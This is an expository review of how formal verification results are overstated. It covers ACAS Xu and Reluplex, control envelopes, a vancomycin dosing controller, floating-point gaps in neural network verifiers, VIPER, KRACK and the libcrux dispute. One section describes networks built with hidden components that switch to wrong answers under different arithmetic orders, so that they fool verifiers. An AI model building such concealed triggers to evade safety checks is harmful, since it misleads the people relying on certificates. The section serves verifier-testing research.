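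Such failures are rare. When Bak and Tran simulated random encounters at constant height, about one in 88,000 ended in a near-collision. They spread the encounters evenly over all speeds and directions, so this is not an estimate for real traffic. Earlier simulations of the networks with sensor noise had put the probability of a near-collision at around one in 10,000, but near-collisions caused by the noise could not be told apart from those caused by faults in the networks.

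Bak and Tran did prove some cases safe. The broadest proof covers aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than an airliner cruises. Another covers a single pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. Both apply only to the version with rounded inputs, and Bak and Tran note that such a proof does not make the original networks safe. They found another collision in the original with the aircraft at 964 feet per second, just below the range of the broadest proof. The proofs also check the separation only once a second, while the fastest intruder can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to the moments in between.

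All of this concerns prototype networks that researchers built as a possible replacement for the table, not the fielded system. "Collision-avoidance system for drones proved unsafe" would also be a misreport, but it would overstate the danger, while the usual misreport overstates safety. Bak and Tran's title avoids this error by including the words "early prototype".

### How other researchers describe the Reluplex result

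Most descriptions by specialists are accurate. In *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), the Reluplex team wrote of verifying "safety properties" of a network that served as the controller for "a prototype" of ACAS Xu. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (2025), Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues say the Reluplex team proved "some safety specifications regarding the model predictions". They also complain that few methods cover a whole system rather than the network inside it. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) repeats almost word for word the original paper's conclusion that success "in verifying properties" of the ACAS Xu networks shows potential for real-world networks.

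Even the accurate versions use "safety" in a technical sense. Dolcetti and colleagues define a network's predictions as safe if they don't violate the given specifications. By that definition, the 42 networks are "safe" for the head-on property, even in encounters where the aircraft cannot avoid each other. An outsider who reads "safety properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network" will probably assume somebody proved the aircraft stay apart.

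*DeepSafe* (2017) describes Reluplex as having been "successfully applied" to a "real-world family" of networks designed as controllers for ACAS Xu, but leaves out that the networks were an early prototype. Katz and colleagues had also used the phrase "real-world", but they mentioned the prototype status in the same sentence.

The other omission concerns the verifier's rounding errors. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026), a case study on drug dosing, lists Reluplex among the first tools to provide "sound and complete verification for deep networks". Katz and colleagues proved that their Reluplex algorithm is sound when it uses exact arithmetic. But the program they ran used rounded arithmetic for speed, and they wrote that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.

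None of these papers claims that Reluplex showed the aircraft to be safe. Outright false descriptions seem to be rare among specialists, but these few papers can't show how the result is described to a wider audience.

### Putting the physics into the specification

Verifying the network and the physical system together, step by step, can close part of the gap. But the errors in such calculations build up, so the guarantees usually cover seconds rather than hours. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer tried four such tools on a network that controls a car's distance from the car in front (*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, NeurIPS 2024). The best result was a guarantee for a tenth of a second, covering 0.009% of the situations of interest.

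Their own method starts with a proof about the car and leaves the network until later. Suppose the car is closing in on the one ahead at speed *v* and can brake at rate *B*. It can still avoid a crash as long as the gap *p* is at least the distance needed to shed that speed:

*p* ≥ *v*²/(2*B*)

At a closing speed of 20 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, the gap has to be at least 40 metres. An acceleration is permitted in a given situation if this condition will still hold at the next decision. The set of permitted actions is called a control envelope. A proof in a logic for moving systems shows that any controller that stays inside the envelope never crashes, however long the trip.

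The verifier then has to prove only that the network always picks a permitted acceleration when the condition holds. This is an open-loop property, like the ones Reluplex checked. Katz and colleagues based their properties on what sensible advice looks like, but Teuber and colleagues derive this one from a proof about the motion, so it implies safety over time.

The method can also find faults. One of their cruise-control networks chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes in simulation. After retraining the network twice, they could prove it safe except at very small gaps, where they suggest an emergency-braking backup. They also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The airship flew for 30,000 steps without a crash, but the verifier then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The failures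 required sequences of gusts that almost never occurred in the test flights.

Their largest test used a sister system of ACAS Xu that issues climb and descend advisories to pilots. It has eight networks for use when an advisory is already in force. For an intruder in level flight, two of the eight passed and six failed. In one failure, the advisory switched from climb to descend, and a near-collision followed six seconds later.

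The two networks that passed did so under certain conditions. The encounter must begin while escape is still possible, the aircraft must respond with at least a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, and the network must receive the true heights and speeds. The analysis also excludes every "clear of conflict" advisory. When the intruder was climbing or descending, a less thorough search found near-collisions for these two networks as well. A reader who knows only the title could easily think that the networks had passed. The abstract does say that the proofs hold "for some scenarios".

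### A "certified" drug-delivery system

*Vancomycert: A Certified Neuro-Symbolic Drug Delivery System (Case Study)*, by Sirman and colleagues, is about dosing vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may leave the infection untreated. The researchers trained a small network to choose a dose every twelve hours from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They call the result an "end-to-end formally verified neural network controller".

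The proof resembles the one for the car. A verifier checks that the concentration before a dose, plus the highest concentration the dose can add, never exceeds a safe limit. The proof assistant Rocq checks a proof that this condition keeps the concentration within the limit for any number of doses, provided that each dose has peaked before the next one. Like the work of Teuber and colleagues, this covers a process over time, not just a single output.

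Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that the trained network "has not been evaluated", because its purpose was to show that the method works, not to dose patients well. Rocq accepts the verifier's result without checking it, so a bug in the verifier could invalidate the proof. The training data came from 50 simulated patients. The proof treats the body as a single container and assumes that patients swallow the drug, but doctors treat severe infections with vancomycin through a drip because the gut absorbs very little of it.

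The specification is also narrower than "safe dosing". It sets only an upper limit, so a network that gave every patient almost nothing would satisfy it while the infection got worse. The total concentration in the main theorem includes only the doses the network has given. It leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start, although that drug affects the size of the first dose.

The abstract fairly describes the main result as a proof that dosing stays below a limit in a simplified model, but Sirman and colleagues overstate it in the title. In a hospital, "certified" suggests that a regulator or an independent body has approved a device for use on patients. Here it means that software checked a proof about equations. Sirman and colleagues don't mention until near the end of the paper that nobody has evaluated the network.

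## Does the proof hold for the program that actually runs?

Most proofs about networks treat the weights, inputs and outputs as real numbers, which have unlimited precision. The programs that run networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round after every step. A proof can therefore hold for the mathematical model but not for the running program. A similar mismatch broke Bentley's binary search. The verifier is also a program, so its own rounding and bugs can produce false proofs.

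### Three numbers and two answers

The usual 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 binary digits, so it can't store odd numbers above 16,777,216. The exact sum of 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 is 1. A computer that adds from left to right in this format rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216, then subtracts and gets 0. A computer that adds the two large numbers first gets 1. In the 64-bit format, both orders give 1.

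Each unit in a network may add up thousands of products, and software splits long sums among many processor cores to save time. The order of addition can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check network computations run by someone else, adds that scheduling can also change the order.

Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can break properties that are certain for real numbers. SoftSign, which some networks use in place of ReLU, divides *x* by 1 + |*x*|. With real numbers, the result never decreases as *x* grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic. Its value is 0.9375 at 15 and about 0.93749994 at 15.00000286. An error of that size changes a classifier's answer only if two classes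 have almost equal scores.

### False certificates

Earlier researchers had seen Reluplex and other verifiers occasionally give wrong answers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to search systematically for certificates that rounding makes false. They trained one small network on handwritten digits and another on CIFAR-10, and used MIPVerify, a verifier designed to either prove robustness or return a counterexample.

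For each network, the researchers picked 32 images with certificates and adjusted the brightness until the verifier could only just certify them. They then searched within the certified distance of each image for a picture that the running program would classify differently. They did this for five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch, a popular software library. The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, including at least one for every combination of network and implementation. A fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

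Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier would certify, so their result doesn't mean that a quarter of ordinary certificates are false. CROWN, a verifier that leaves wider margins, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the adjusted ones. Jia and Rinard had to build a network specifically to get a false certificate from CROWN.

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a distance of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 is not a guaranteed fix, because nobody has shown that the error is always smaller than the difference.

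### Sound in theory and sound in practice

A verifier can handle its own rounding correctly and still be wrong about the deployed program. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program could produce.

Suppose a verifier computes the three-number sum using intervals, always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. If it adds the two large numbers first, both bounds are 1. That range contains the exact answer but not the 0 that a program adding from left to right would produce. If the verifier also adds from left to right, the first step gives a range from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218, and the final range, from 0 to 2, contains both answers.

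Szász and colleagues proved that bounds computed by adding numbers in one order can miss the result of adding them in another, and they suspect that finding an order that is always safe is computationally intractable. If the program always adds in one known order, a verifier that uses the same order, precision and rounding rules is practically sound.

To test existing verifiers, researchers added a small component to a digit classifier. The component reacts to the precision or order of the arithmetic and can switch the network from normal to wrong answers. Accuracy was 98.11% in the normal state and 0.11% in the switched state. For one of the modified networks, processing images ten at a time instead of one at a time on a graphics chip was enough to raise accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%.

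The test covered eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. The verifiers included MIPVerify, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, which is part of the software that won VNN-COMP in 2026. A practically sound verifier would have certified none of the images. All ten configurations failed on the network that reacts to precision. Of the three networks that react to the order of addition, all ten configurations passed on the easiest, four passed on the next, and none passed on the hardest.

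The hardest network never misbehaved in the eight computing environments that Szász and colleagues tried. They still count it as a failure for the verifiers, because nobody can list every order of operations that a complicated system might use. That is a fair standard for something called a proof. But the paper's title shouldn't be taken to mean that most certificates are false in practice, since the researchers tested only networks built to deceive verifiers.

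### Does rounding affect ordinary networks?

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), Toby Murray, co-author of the 2018 paper on the fine print of proofs, examined a formally verified certifier that Murray had developed earlier with two colleagues. Like LipNeXt, the certifier relies on a limit on how steeply a network's scores can change. It computes with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors itself. Murray tested both ordinary and manipulated networks.

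Murray found false certificates for three ordinary networks, but only at straight-line distances between 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are smaller than anyone would normally certify. At the usual distances for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, Murray searched around every certified test image, more than 22,000 in all, and found no nearby image that the running program classified differently.

Murray then altered the weights in a way that makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic but magnifies the rounding errors about a million times. The altered digit network was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. For the other two altered networks, at least 204 (2.5%) and 370 (7.9%) of the certificates were false.

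Rounding errors rarely invalidate the certificates of ordinary networks, because most images pass the certifier's check by a margin far larger than those errors. Rounding is therefore probably a minor worry for a company that trains its own network and runs it in 32-bit arithmetic, but it is a serious one for a buyer who accepts a stranger's network because it comes with a certificate.

The evidence on ordinary networks is limited because Murray's three networks are small and the certifier leaves wide margins. Numerical precision also matters. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates for the ordinary networks at distances of up to 0.009. Manino and colleagues note that specialised chips often use 16 or even 8 bits.

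### Bugs in the verifiers

A verifier whose method is sound in theory can still contain programming errors. The VNN-COMP competition exposes some of these errors when two verifiers give opposite answers to the same task. The organisers accept the report of a violation if it comes with a valid counterexample. A verifier loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a correct one.

In the main part of the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 verifiers had at least one answer counted as incorrect. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, an early version by a single developer, had 955. Not all of these were false proofs, because the count includes violations reported without a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, had no incorrect answers, although its developer describes it as "vibe-coded", meaning an AI wrote much of it.

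Rounding complicates even the checking of a counterexample. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the permitted limits. Ladner and colleagues explain that two opposite answers could therefore both count as correct. The input must now respect the limits exactly, but the organisers compute the output with one reference program, which also rounds, so the verdict on a very close case can still depend on that program.

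Comparing verifiers exposes a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proving every verification task for a set of vision transformers, and no competing verifier found a counterexample to any of the proofs. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an outside solver that Marabou used.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (*SoundnessBench*, 2024) cite this case as a reason to test verifiers on tasks with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to be robust except at planted inputs, and kept 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find. Because each of these tasks has a known counterexample, any reported proof of robustness for one must be false.

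Three of the four verifiers in the test reported false proofs. The 2023 version of Marabou did so on 29 of the 30 planted tasks for three networks, and its developers could only guess at the cause. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same two networks because both relied on a library that assumed a particular setting in one type of layer and gave wrong bounds, without warning, when the setting was different. Anyone who took the agreement between these two verifiers as independent confirmation would have been misled. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The researchers who built the test include Huan Zhang, who co-leads the α,β-CROWN team, and they deserve credit for reporting that tool's failure.

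VNN-COMP has adopted the idea of testing verifiers on tasks with known answers. Every task in its 2025 version of SoundnessBench had a counterexample, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) warned that any reported proof probably meant a bug. The 2026 contest also included 100 artificial tasks with known answers, half of them true and half false. Four verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, answered all 100 correctly.

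### What the remedies cover

One remedy is to add an allowance for rounding. Murray's new method keeps the real-number bound, calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere within the certified distance, and certifies an image only if the winning class's lead covers both. The method rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments and takes milliseconds per image, but it also rejects some robust images. The certified share fell only from 95.7% to 95.5% for the digit images, but from 46.1% to 18.9% for CIFAR-10. Using measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network raised the CIFAR-10 share to 33.0%.

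This allowance covers any order of addition, as long as every operation follows the standard rounding rules. It does not cover smooth functions such as the sigmoid, and the certifier certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the machine-checked version assumes one fixed order of addition. Murray acknowledges that nobody has formally verified the certifier, which is about 2,000 lines of Python.

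Murray also describes ERAN, a toolkit that includes DeepPoly, as "floating-point-sound", although DeepPoly had given wrong results for two of the networks built by Szász and colleagues. Jia and Rinard had asked the developers of such verifiers to state which implementations their results hold for, which a reader can't tell from the word "sound" alone.

Another approach is to verify the network as ordinary software, with tools that account for the actual number formats and order of operations in the code. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 small C programs, ranging from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and tested eight software verifiers on them. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, gave a wrong one for 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

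Earlier results suggest the tools are improving, but even a successful proof would leave gaps. The C standard doesn't specify exactly how mathematical functions round, so the proof has to assume a particular implementation. A proof about C code also doesn't cover a different program that runs the same network on a GPU.

Engineers can instead make the arithmetic easier to predict. They can force the computer to add in a fixed order, though *TAO* notes that this slows the program and takes engineering effort. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate results to a coarse grid, so that rounding each result to the nearest grid point removes the error. A verifier can then match the program exactly, but only for networks designed this way, and researchers know less about how to make such networks robust.

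None of this protects against bugs in the verifier. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a result of "proved" has to be taken on trust. Some verifiers therefore write out a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. The checker would catch a false proof like Marabou's even if no other verifier had found a counterexample. According to Zhou and colleagues, only certain verifiers support this. The VNN-COMP organisers call mandatory proofs a long-term goal. Even a checked proof doesn't account for rounding if it is about real numbers.

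George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, point out that engineers usually train a network in one system, export it to another format and give the exported copy to a verifier. If the conversion changes, say, how the network treats the edges of an image, the proof may hold for the exported copy but not for the original network. TorchLean tries to prevent this by having the user define the network once in the proof assistant Lean, then run and verify it from that definition. Outside verifiers can supply bounds, which Lean checks before accepting a result.

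TorchLean removes the gap left by exporting and reduces the need to trust outside verifiers. It also includes a precise model of 32-bit arithmetic, but using that model is extremely slow. One stage of work on a small controller took 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times as long. On 30 digit-recognition tasks, TorchLean's built-in methods proved at most six, while an outside verifier produced bounds sufficient for 13.

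For speed, TorchLean can also run networks on graphics chips or with the computer's built-in floating-point numbers. George and colleagues clearly list both as things that users have to trust or test, because Lean's logic can't be used to reason about them. But their results table labels the checked results for the 30 tasks "Lean-verified", even though the program that checked the bounds used the built-in floating-point numbers. A reader who sees only the label could reasonably think Lean had proved the whole result.

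## How were verified chips and cryptographic code oversold?

Every verified product has a verification boundary, which *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) defines as the line between code with machine-checked proofs and code trusted without them. Sellers and readers often treat the proofs as covering more than they do. This happened with a British microprocessor in the 1980s, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks, and a cryptographic library that was the subject of a public dispute in 2026.

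### VIPER: an unfinished proof

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a research station of Britain's Ministry of Defence, designed the VIPER microprocessor for jobs in which a fault could kill people, such as flying aircraft and controlling nuclear power plants. The designers kept it simple so that proofs would be feasible. It has few instructions, allows no ordinary interrupts and stops when it detects an error. They planned to describe it at four levels and prove that each level does what the one above requires:

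1. The top level states how each instruction changes the memory and the registers that a programmer can see.
2. The major-state level splits an instruction into steps, such as fetching it and reading the memory.
3. The block level describes the main units, such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit, and the connections between them.
4. The gate level is the circuit design, which two manufacturers produced.

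People connected with the project soon wrote as if the whole chain of proof were complete. In 1987 two of the designers, W. J. Cullyer and Clive Pygott, wrote in an engineering journal that they had used formal methods to "prove that the gate-level realisations conform to this top-level specification". A brochure from Charter Technologies, which sold development tools for the chip, advertised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". The application form for a VIPER symposium at RSRE used the same words.

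The evidence for each link was weaker than that:

| Link | Evidence | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major-state level | A machine-checked proof | Any examination of the arithmetic |
| Top level to block level | A machine-checked account of what the block level does for each instruction | The comparison with the top level |
| Block level to gate level | Simulation with more than 6,000 test patterns | A proof that the patterns cover every case |

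The first two rows are the work of Avra Cohn at the University of Cambridge, whom RSRE had hired to produce the machine-checked proofs. The first proof took six months and more than a million inference steps. It exposed mistakes in the major-state level that an earlier hand proof had missed. For example, the description checked whether the previous instruction was legal, not the one just fetched. But both levels use the same formula for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not require working out what the formula does. Cohn wrote in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that nobody could usefully call VIPER "verified" on that basis alone.

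For the block level, Cohn first had to turn a set of formulas and a drawing into one formal description, partly by guessing from the names of the wires. In the first attempt, Cohn swapped two of the names, still got plausible results, and noticed the mistake only later, by chance. From the corrected version, Cohn derived a full account of what the block level does for each instruction, but never proved that it matches the top level, because money was short and nobody had yet developed the necessary theory of bit strings. Some of the unproved comparisons look easy, such as an addition in which the top level keeps the last 32 bits of a 34-bit sum and the block level keeps the last 32 bits of a 33-bit sum. Cohn described others as neither obviously correct nor obviously incorrect.

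RSRE relied on simulation for the last link. Testing every input of a 32-bit adder would take 585 years at a billion tests a second, because there are 2⁶⁴ pairs of numbers. RSRE's method, called intelligent exhaustion, reduces the number of tests by marking some inputs as "unknown". If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so one test covers two cases. RSRE found errors in the manufacturers' early designs with this method. But checking the carry output of an *n*-bit adder still takes about 2ⁿ⁺² patterns, which is 64 for 4 bits and 17 billion for 32. RSRE therefore tested the arithmetic unit in eight 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the logic that joins them.

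Several of the chip's safety features were outside the proofs. An operator can reset VIPER, and the chip stops itself if the memory doesn't respond in time, but the top-level specification describes neither feature. Cohn had to assume that no reset or time-out occurs, and a finished proof would have needed the same assumption. The whole verification effort could have missed an error in how the chip resets, leaving it in the manufactured chip.

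Neither Cohn nor the later reviewers reported a VIPER chip that failed because of a design error. Cohn found mistakes in the top two levels but none of them in the chips, which manufacturers were already building when the proof work began. The manufacturers had apparently worked from different documents, so a proof about Cohn's models provided little evidence about whether their chips were correct.

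Cohn proposed that nobody should call a system "verified" without naming the level of the models, the features that the specification leaves out and the assumptions about normal operation. Cohn allowed that the brochure's "proof that the chip conforms" might just be loose language for a proof about a design. But a consultant had written in a VIPER newsletter that the gate-level design "has been proven to conform", and Cohn said that this could be called a false claim. Such statements "could have catastrophic results" if taken as an assurance that the design cannot fail. By then engineers were using the chip in systems that release weapons from aircraft.

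NASA commissioned a review from Computational Logic, a company in Texas. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified". They also found that the top-level specification doesn't define what its additions mean as numbers, so a programmer couldn't use it to prove that a program adds two signed numbers correctly. Brock and Hunt had a stake in the comparison, because they measured VIPER against the FM8502, a processor verified at their own company. But Cohn had said much the same about the unfinished work, and the reviewers credited RSRE with specifying its chip more thoroughly than was usual in ordinary engineering.

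John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, accepted in the foreword to their report that the upper-level proof was incomplete. He said the team's confidence rested on "careful (but informal) argument, simulation, and testing of actual chips". RSRE had replaced intelligent exhaustion with a better method, and in 1989 it used the new method to recheck the latest version of the chip. The recheck confirmed everything except the comparators, the circuits that detect disagreement between two VIPERs running as a pair, because they had too many inputs for the method to handle. Kershaw also conceded Fetzer's point that a proof can't cover a physical device. But the main objection, from Cohn and the reviewers, was that the proofs between the written descriptions of the chip were unfinished, and a proof can cover those descriptions.

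Charter Technologies sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, alleging among other things that the claims of proof had misrepresented the chip. If the allegation was right, Charter had also passed the misrepresentation on, because it had printed such a claim in its own brochure in 1987. The company went out of business before the case came to trial, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw in the controversy a "fundamental disagreement about the meaning of 'proof'". There was some disagreement of that kind, since RSRE had described intelligent exhaustion as formal proof in the title of a technical report, but the comparison that nobody finished was not a proof under any meaning of the word.

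### WPA2: a proof that stopped before the key was used

WPA2 is the security standard that most Wi-Fi networks adopted in the years after 2004. When a phone joins a network, the phone and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford University published a proof that this four-way handshake keeps the key secret and assures each side of the other's identity. The proof was complete and still holds. Many people came to describe the handshake as proven secure.

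In October 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven, a Belgian university, published an attack called KRACK, short for "key reinstallation attack". It exploits what a device does with the key after agreeing on it:

1. The third message tells the phone to install the key. Installing it also sets a packet counter to its starting value.
2. The phone sends the fourth message and starts to encrypt. It uses the key and the counter to produce a different string of bits, the keystream, for each packet.
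3. An attacker positioned between the two devices blocks the fourth message, so the access point sends the third one again.
4. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets the counter. New packets now get the same keystreams as old ones.

An attacker can read traffic if a keystream is reused. In the simplest case, encryption flips the packet's bits wherever the keystream has a 1. Suppose the attacker knows that an old packet contained 0101 and saw it sent over the air as 0110. The keystream must have been 0011. If a new packet is sent as 1111 with the same keystream, flipping its last two bits gives its content, 1100.

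Vanhoef and Piessens explained that none of this violates the proved properties. The attacker never learns the key that the two devices agreed on, and can't forge a handshake message. The mathematical models left out when a device should install the key, so they couldn't rule out installing it twice. Worse, some Linux and Android devices replaced the key with zeros on the second installation. The agreed key stayed secret there too, but those devices were no longer using it.

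Changhua He and colleagues had stated which properties they proved. Shortening their result to "proven secure" overstated it, because the phrase presents the secrecy of a key as the security of a connection. Even Vanhoef and Piessens used the phrase in their abstract, before explaining in the paper what it covered. Manufacturers fixed the flaw with software updates, and in 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a proof for the patched protocol, using a model that includes key installation.

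### libcrux: the vendor's claim and the critic's findings

Cryspen, a verified software company, develops libcrux, a cryptographic library written in the programming language Rust. The library includes ML-KEM, which two parties use to agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which signs messages. Both are new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Cryspen's tool hax translates the Rust code into F*, a language in which a computer can check proofs about the code.

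The documentation page for Cryspen's *libcrux 0.0.4* has the unqualified title "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library", although the same page includes a warning that the library is a pre-release with no supported version. On its blog, Cryspen wrote that it had implemented ML-KEM "and formally verified its correctness with hax".

The main critic, Nadim Kobeissi, has a commercial interest in the matter. Kobeissi founded Symbolic Software, a cryptography consultancy that works in the same field as Cryspen. In May 2026 the firm released a competitor to hpke-rs, another of the libraries it had criticised. Kobeissi's paper now calls the vendor CE Labs. That is the name of a company that split off from Cryspen in June 2026, according to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026).

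The dispute began in November 2025, when the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same starting data on different computers. Some ARM processors lack an instruction that the library uses, and the unverified substitute for it passed on the wrong values. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) used this incident as the first example in its case against the "high-assurance" label, and added several new findings.

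The latest version of Kobeissi's paper lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, eleven of them new. Nine are in unverified code. The vulnerabilities vary widely in severity. One, a byte-order mismatch, caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another resembles KRACK, because hpke-rs numbers its messages with a 32-bit counter that silently returns to zero. An attacker could exploit it only after about 4.3 billion messages in one session. A third reduces the number of possible signing keys from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²⁵¹, which Symbolic Software itself says is still far too many to guess.

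The remaining four are in the specifications and proofs. Before Symbolic Software published any of these, Cryspen had replied to the first findings.

### Bhargavan's reply

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, responded on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan wrote that a library that uses formal verification can still have bugs, and that it is important to resist oversimplifying for a wider audience. In Bhargavan's view, Cryspen had always described its methods and their limits clearly to users and customers, but it had begun revising its website and documentation that week.

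Like van Oorschot and Herley, Bhargavan valued proofs because they leave reviewers less to check. His main evidence was HACL\*, an older library now used in Firefox and Linux. Researchers wrote 245,000 lines of verified F\* code for it, which a compiler turned into 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The package also needs 1,800 lines of unverified C, a little over 1% of the total. In nine years, the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified code. But Bhargavan wrote that the proofs do not unconditionally guarantee the program that runs, because people still have to trust F\*, the compilers and the system software.

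Cryspen had likewise verified many of the core modules of ML-KEM and ML-DSA in libcrux, but not the whole library, and the repository documented which modules and properties had proofs. Bhargavan acknowledged two bugs, both in unverified code, and took the blame for the one Valsorda had reported. Cryspen also offered no proof that the compiled program is safe from attackers who measure how long it takes to run. People considering such a young library should talk to its developers first, and reviewers should report problems privately and be patient.

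The two statements in Bhargavan's reply that turned out to matter most were that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and that Cryspen accepts a proposed change to the library only after all the code passes verification again.

### Were there bugs in the verified code?

Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, answered on the same day with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), which describes two mistakes in the specification of ML-KEM and one false statement in a proof.

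The first mistake is in decompression, which turns a *d*-bit number *y* back into a number between 0 and 3,328. The standard defines the result as 3329 × *y* / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. A program can compute this by adding half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, to 3329 × *y* before dividing and dropping the remainder. For *d* = 4 and *y* = 1, that gives (3329 + 8)/16, which becomes 208 once the remainder is dropped. Cryspen's specification instead adds 1,664, a constant that belongs to the reverse operation, and gets 312. The program itself uses the right formula and returns 208.

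The running code was therefore correct, but nobody can prove that a program returning 208 satisfies a specification that requires 312. Cryspen's status table nevertheless listed the module linking this code to the specification as verified for correctness. According to Symbolic Software, the build settings made the proof checker "admit" that module, which means accepting its claims without checking them.

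The second mistake is that the specification of encryption adds two quantities in different mathematical representations without first converting one of them. Here too, the program performs the step correctly.

In the third finding, one proof includes the claim that certain 12-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4,095, all fit into a single bit. Somebody had apparently copied the line from a similar proof and forgotten to change the number. A proof checker would have rejected it. But by default, the build settings accepted slow modules without checking them, and Symbolic Software found no automated run in the repository that switched the checking on. The status table listed "yes" for correctness, although a comment at the top of the file read "Lax", meaning only lightly checked.

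Bhargavan's first statement holds in a narrow sense, since none of the three findings makes the program compute a wrong answer. The second is hard to reconcile with what Symbolic Software found in the build settings. The vendor made the clearest overstatement in its status table, where it told technically minded users that particular proofs were complete when the computer had never checked them.

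The critic, Symbolic Software, overstated some things as well. Its phrase "bugs in verified code" is an odd description of correct code whose proofs nobody had run. It also wrote that the wrong decompression formula disagrees with the standard on every input, for each of the five values of *d* it lists. This is true for four of them, but for *d* = 11 the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including zero. The argument still works, because a single disagreement is enough to make the proof impossible.

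More seriously, the first post may misquote Cryspen. It begins by saying, in Symbolic Software's own words, that Cryspen's marketing amounts to a claim that the library is "safe to use and free of bugs". Later it puts "free of bugs" in quotation marks as the company's claim, without citing a source. If Cryspen never used the phrase, Symbolic Software turned its own paraphrase into a quotation.

### Five ways to fail, and Amazon's library

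Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types. The descriptions below roughly follow *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of the paper by the threat-intelligence company Red Sky Alliance. The examples come from Symbolic Software's posts.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Processor-specific code behaves differently from the model | Keys and signatures that differ between computers |
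| Code that calls a verified routine omits a check or mishandles an error | One malformed message crashes the program |
| The specification omits something that users need | Anyone can turn a valid signature into a second valid one |
| Code that joins verified routines contains a slip | Key generation alters the secret before scrambling it instead of after |
| The specification or the proof is wrong | The decompression constant |

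The first four types match Bhargavan's experience that bugs cluster around the verified core. The last type is more worrying because reviewers who trust the label will spend their time elsewhere.

Kobeissi also examined the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure, but Amazon had managed them better. Red Sky Alliance reports that Amazon says its proofs cover portions of the library, runs the proofs automatically on every change and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified for which processors. The comparison suggests that the simplified label on libcrux was avoidable, though Kobeissi's own product competes with those of only one of the two companies.

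### What each side said later

Later in February, Symbolic Software reported three more problems in ML-DSA. In two of them, the running code departed from the standard, and Cryspen had fixed both by 6 March (Symbolic Software, 2026). The third was the last of the four errors in specifications and proofs. A formula that should multiply two numbers multiplies one of them by itself, which makes any proof that relies on it worthless.

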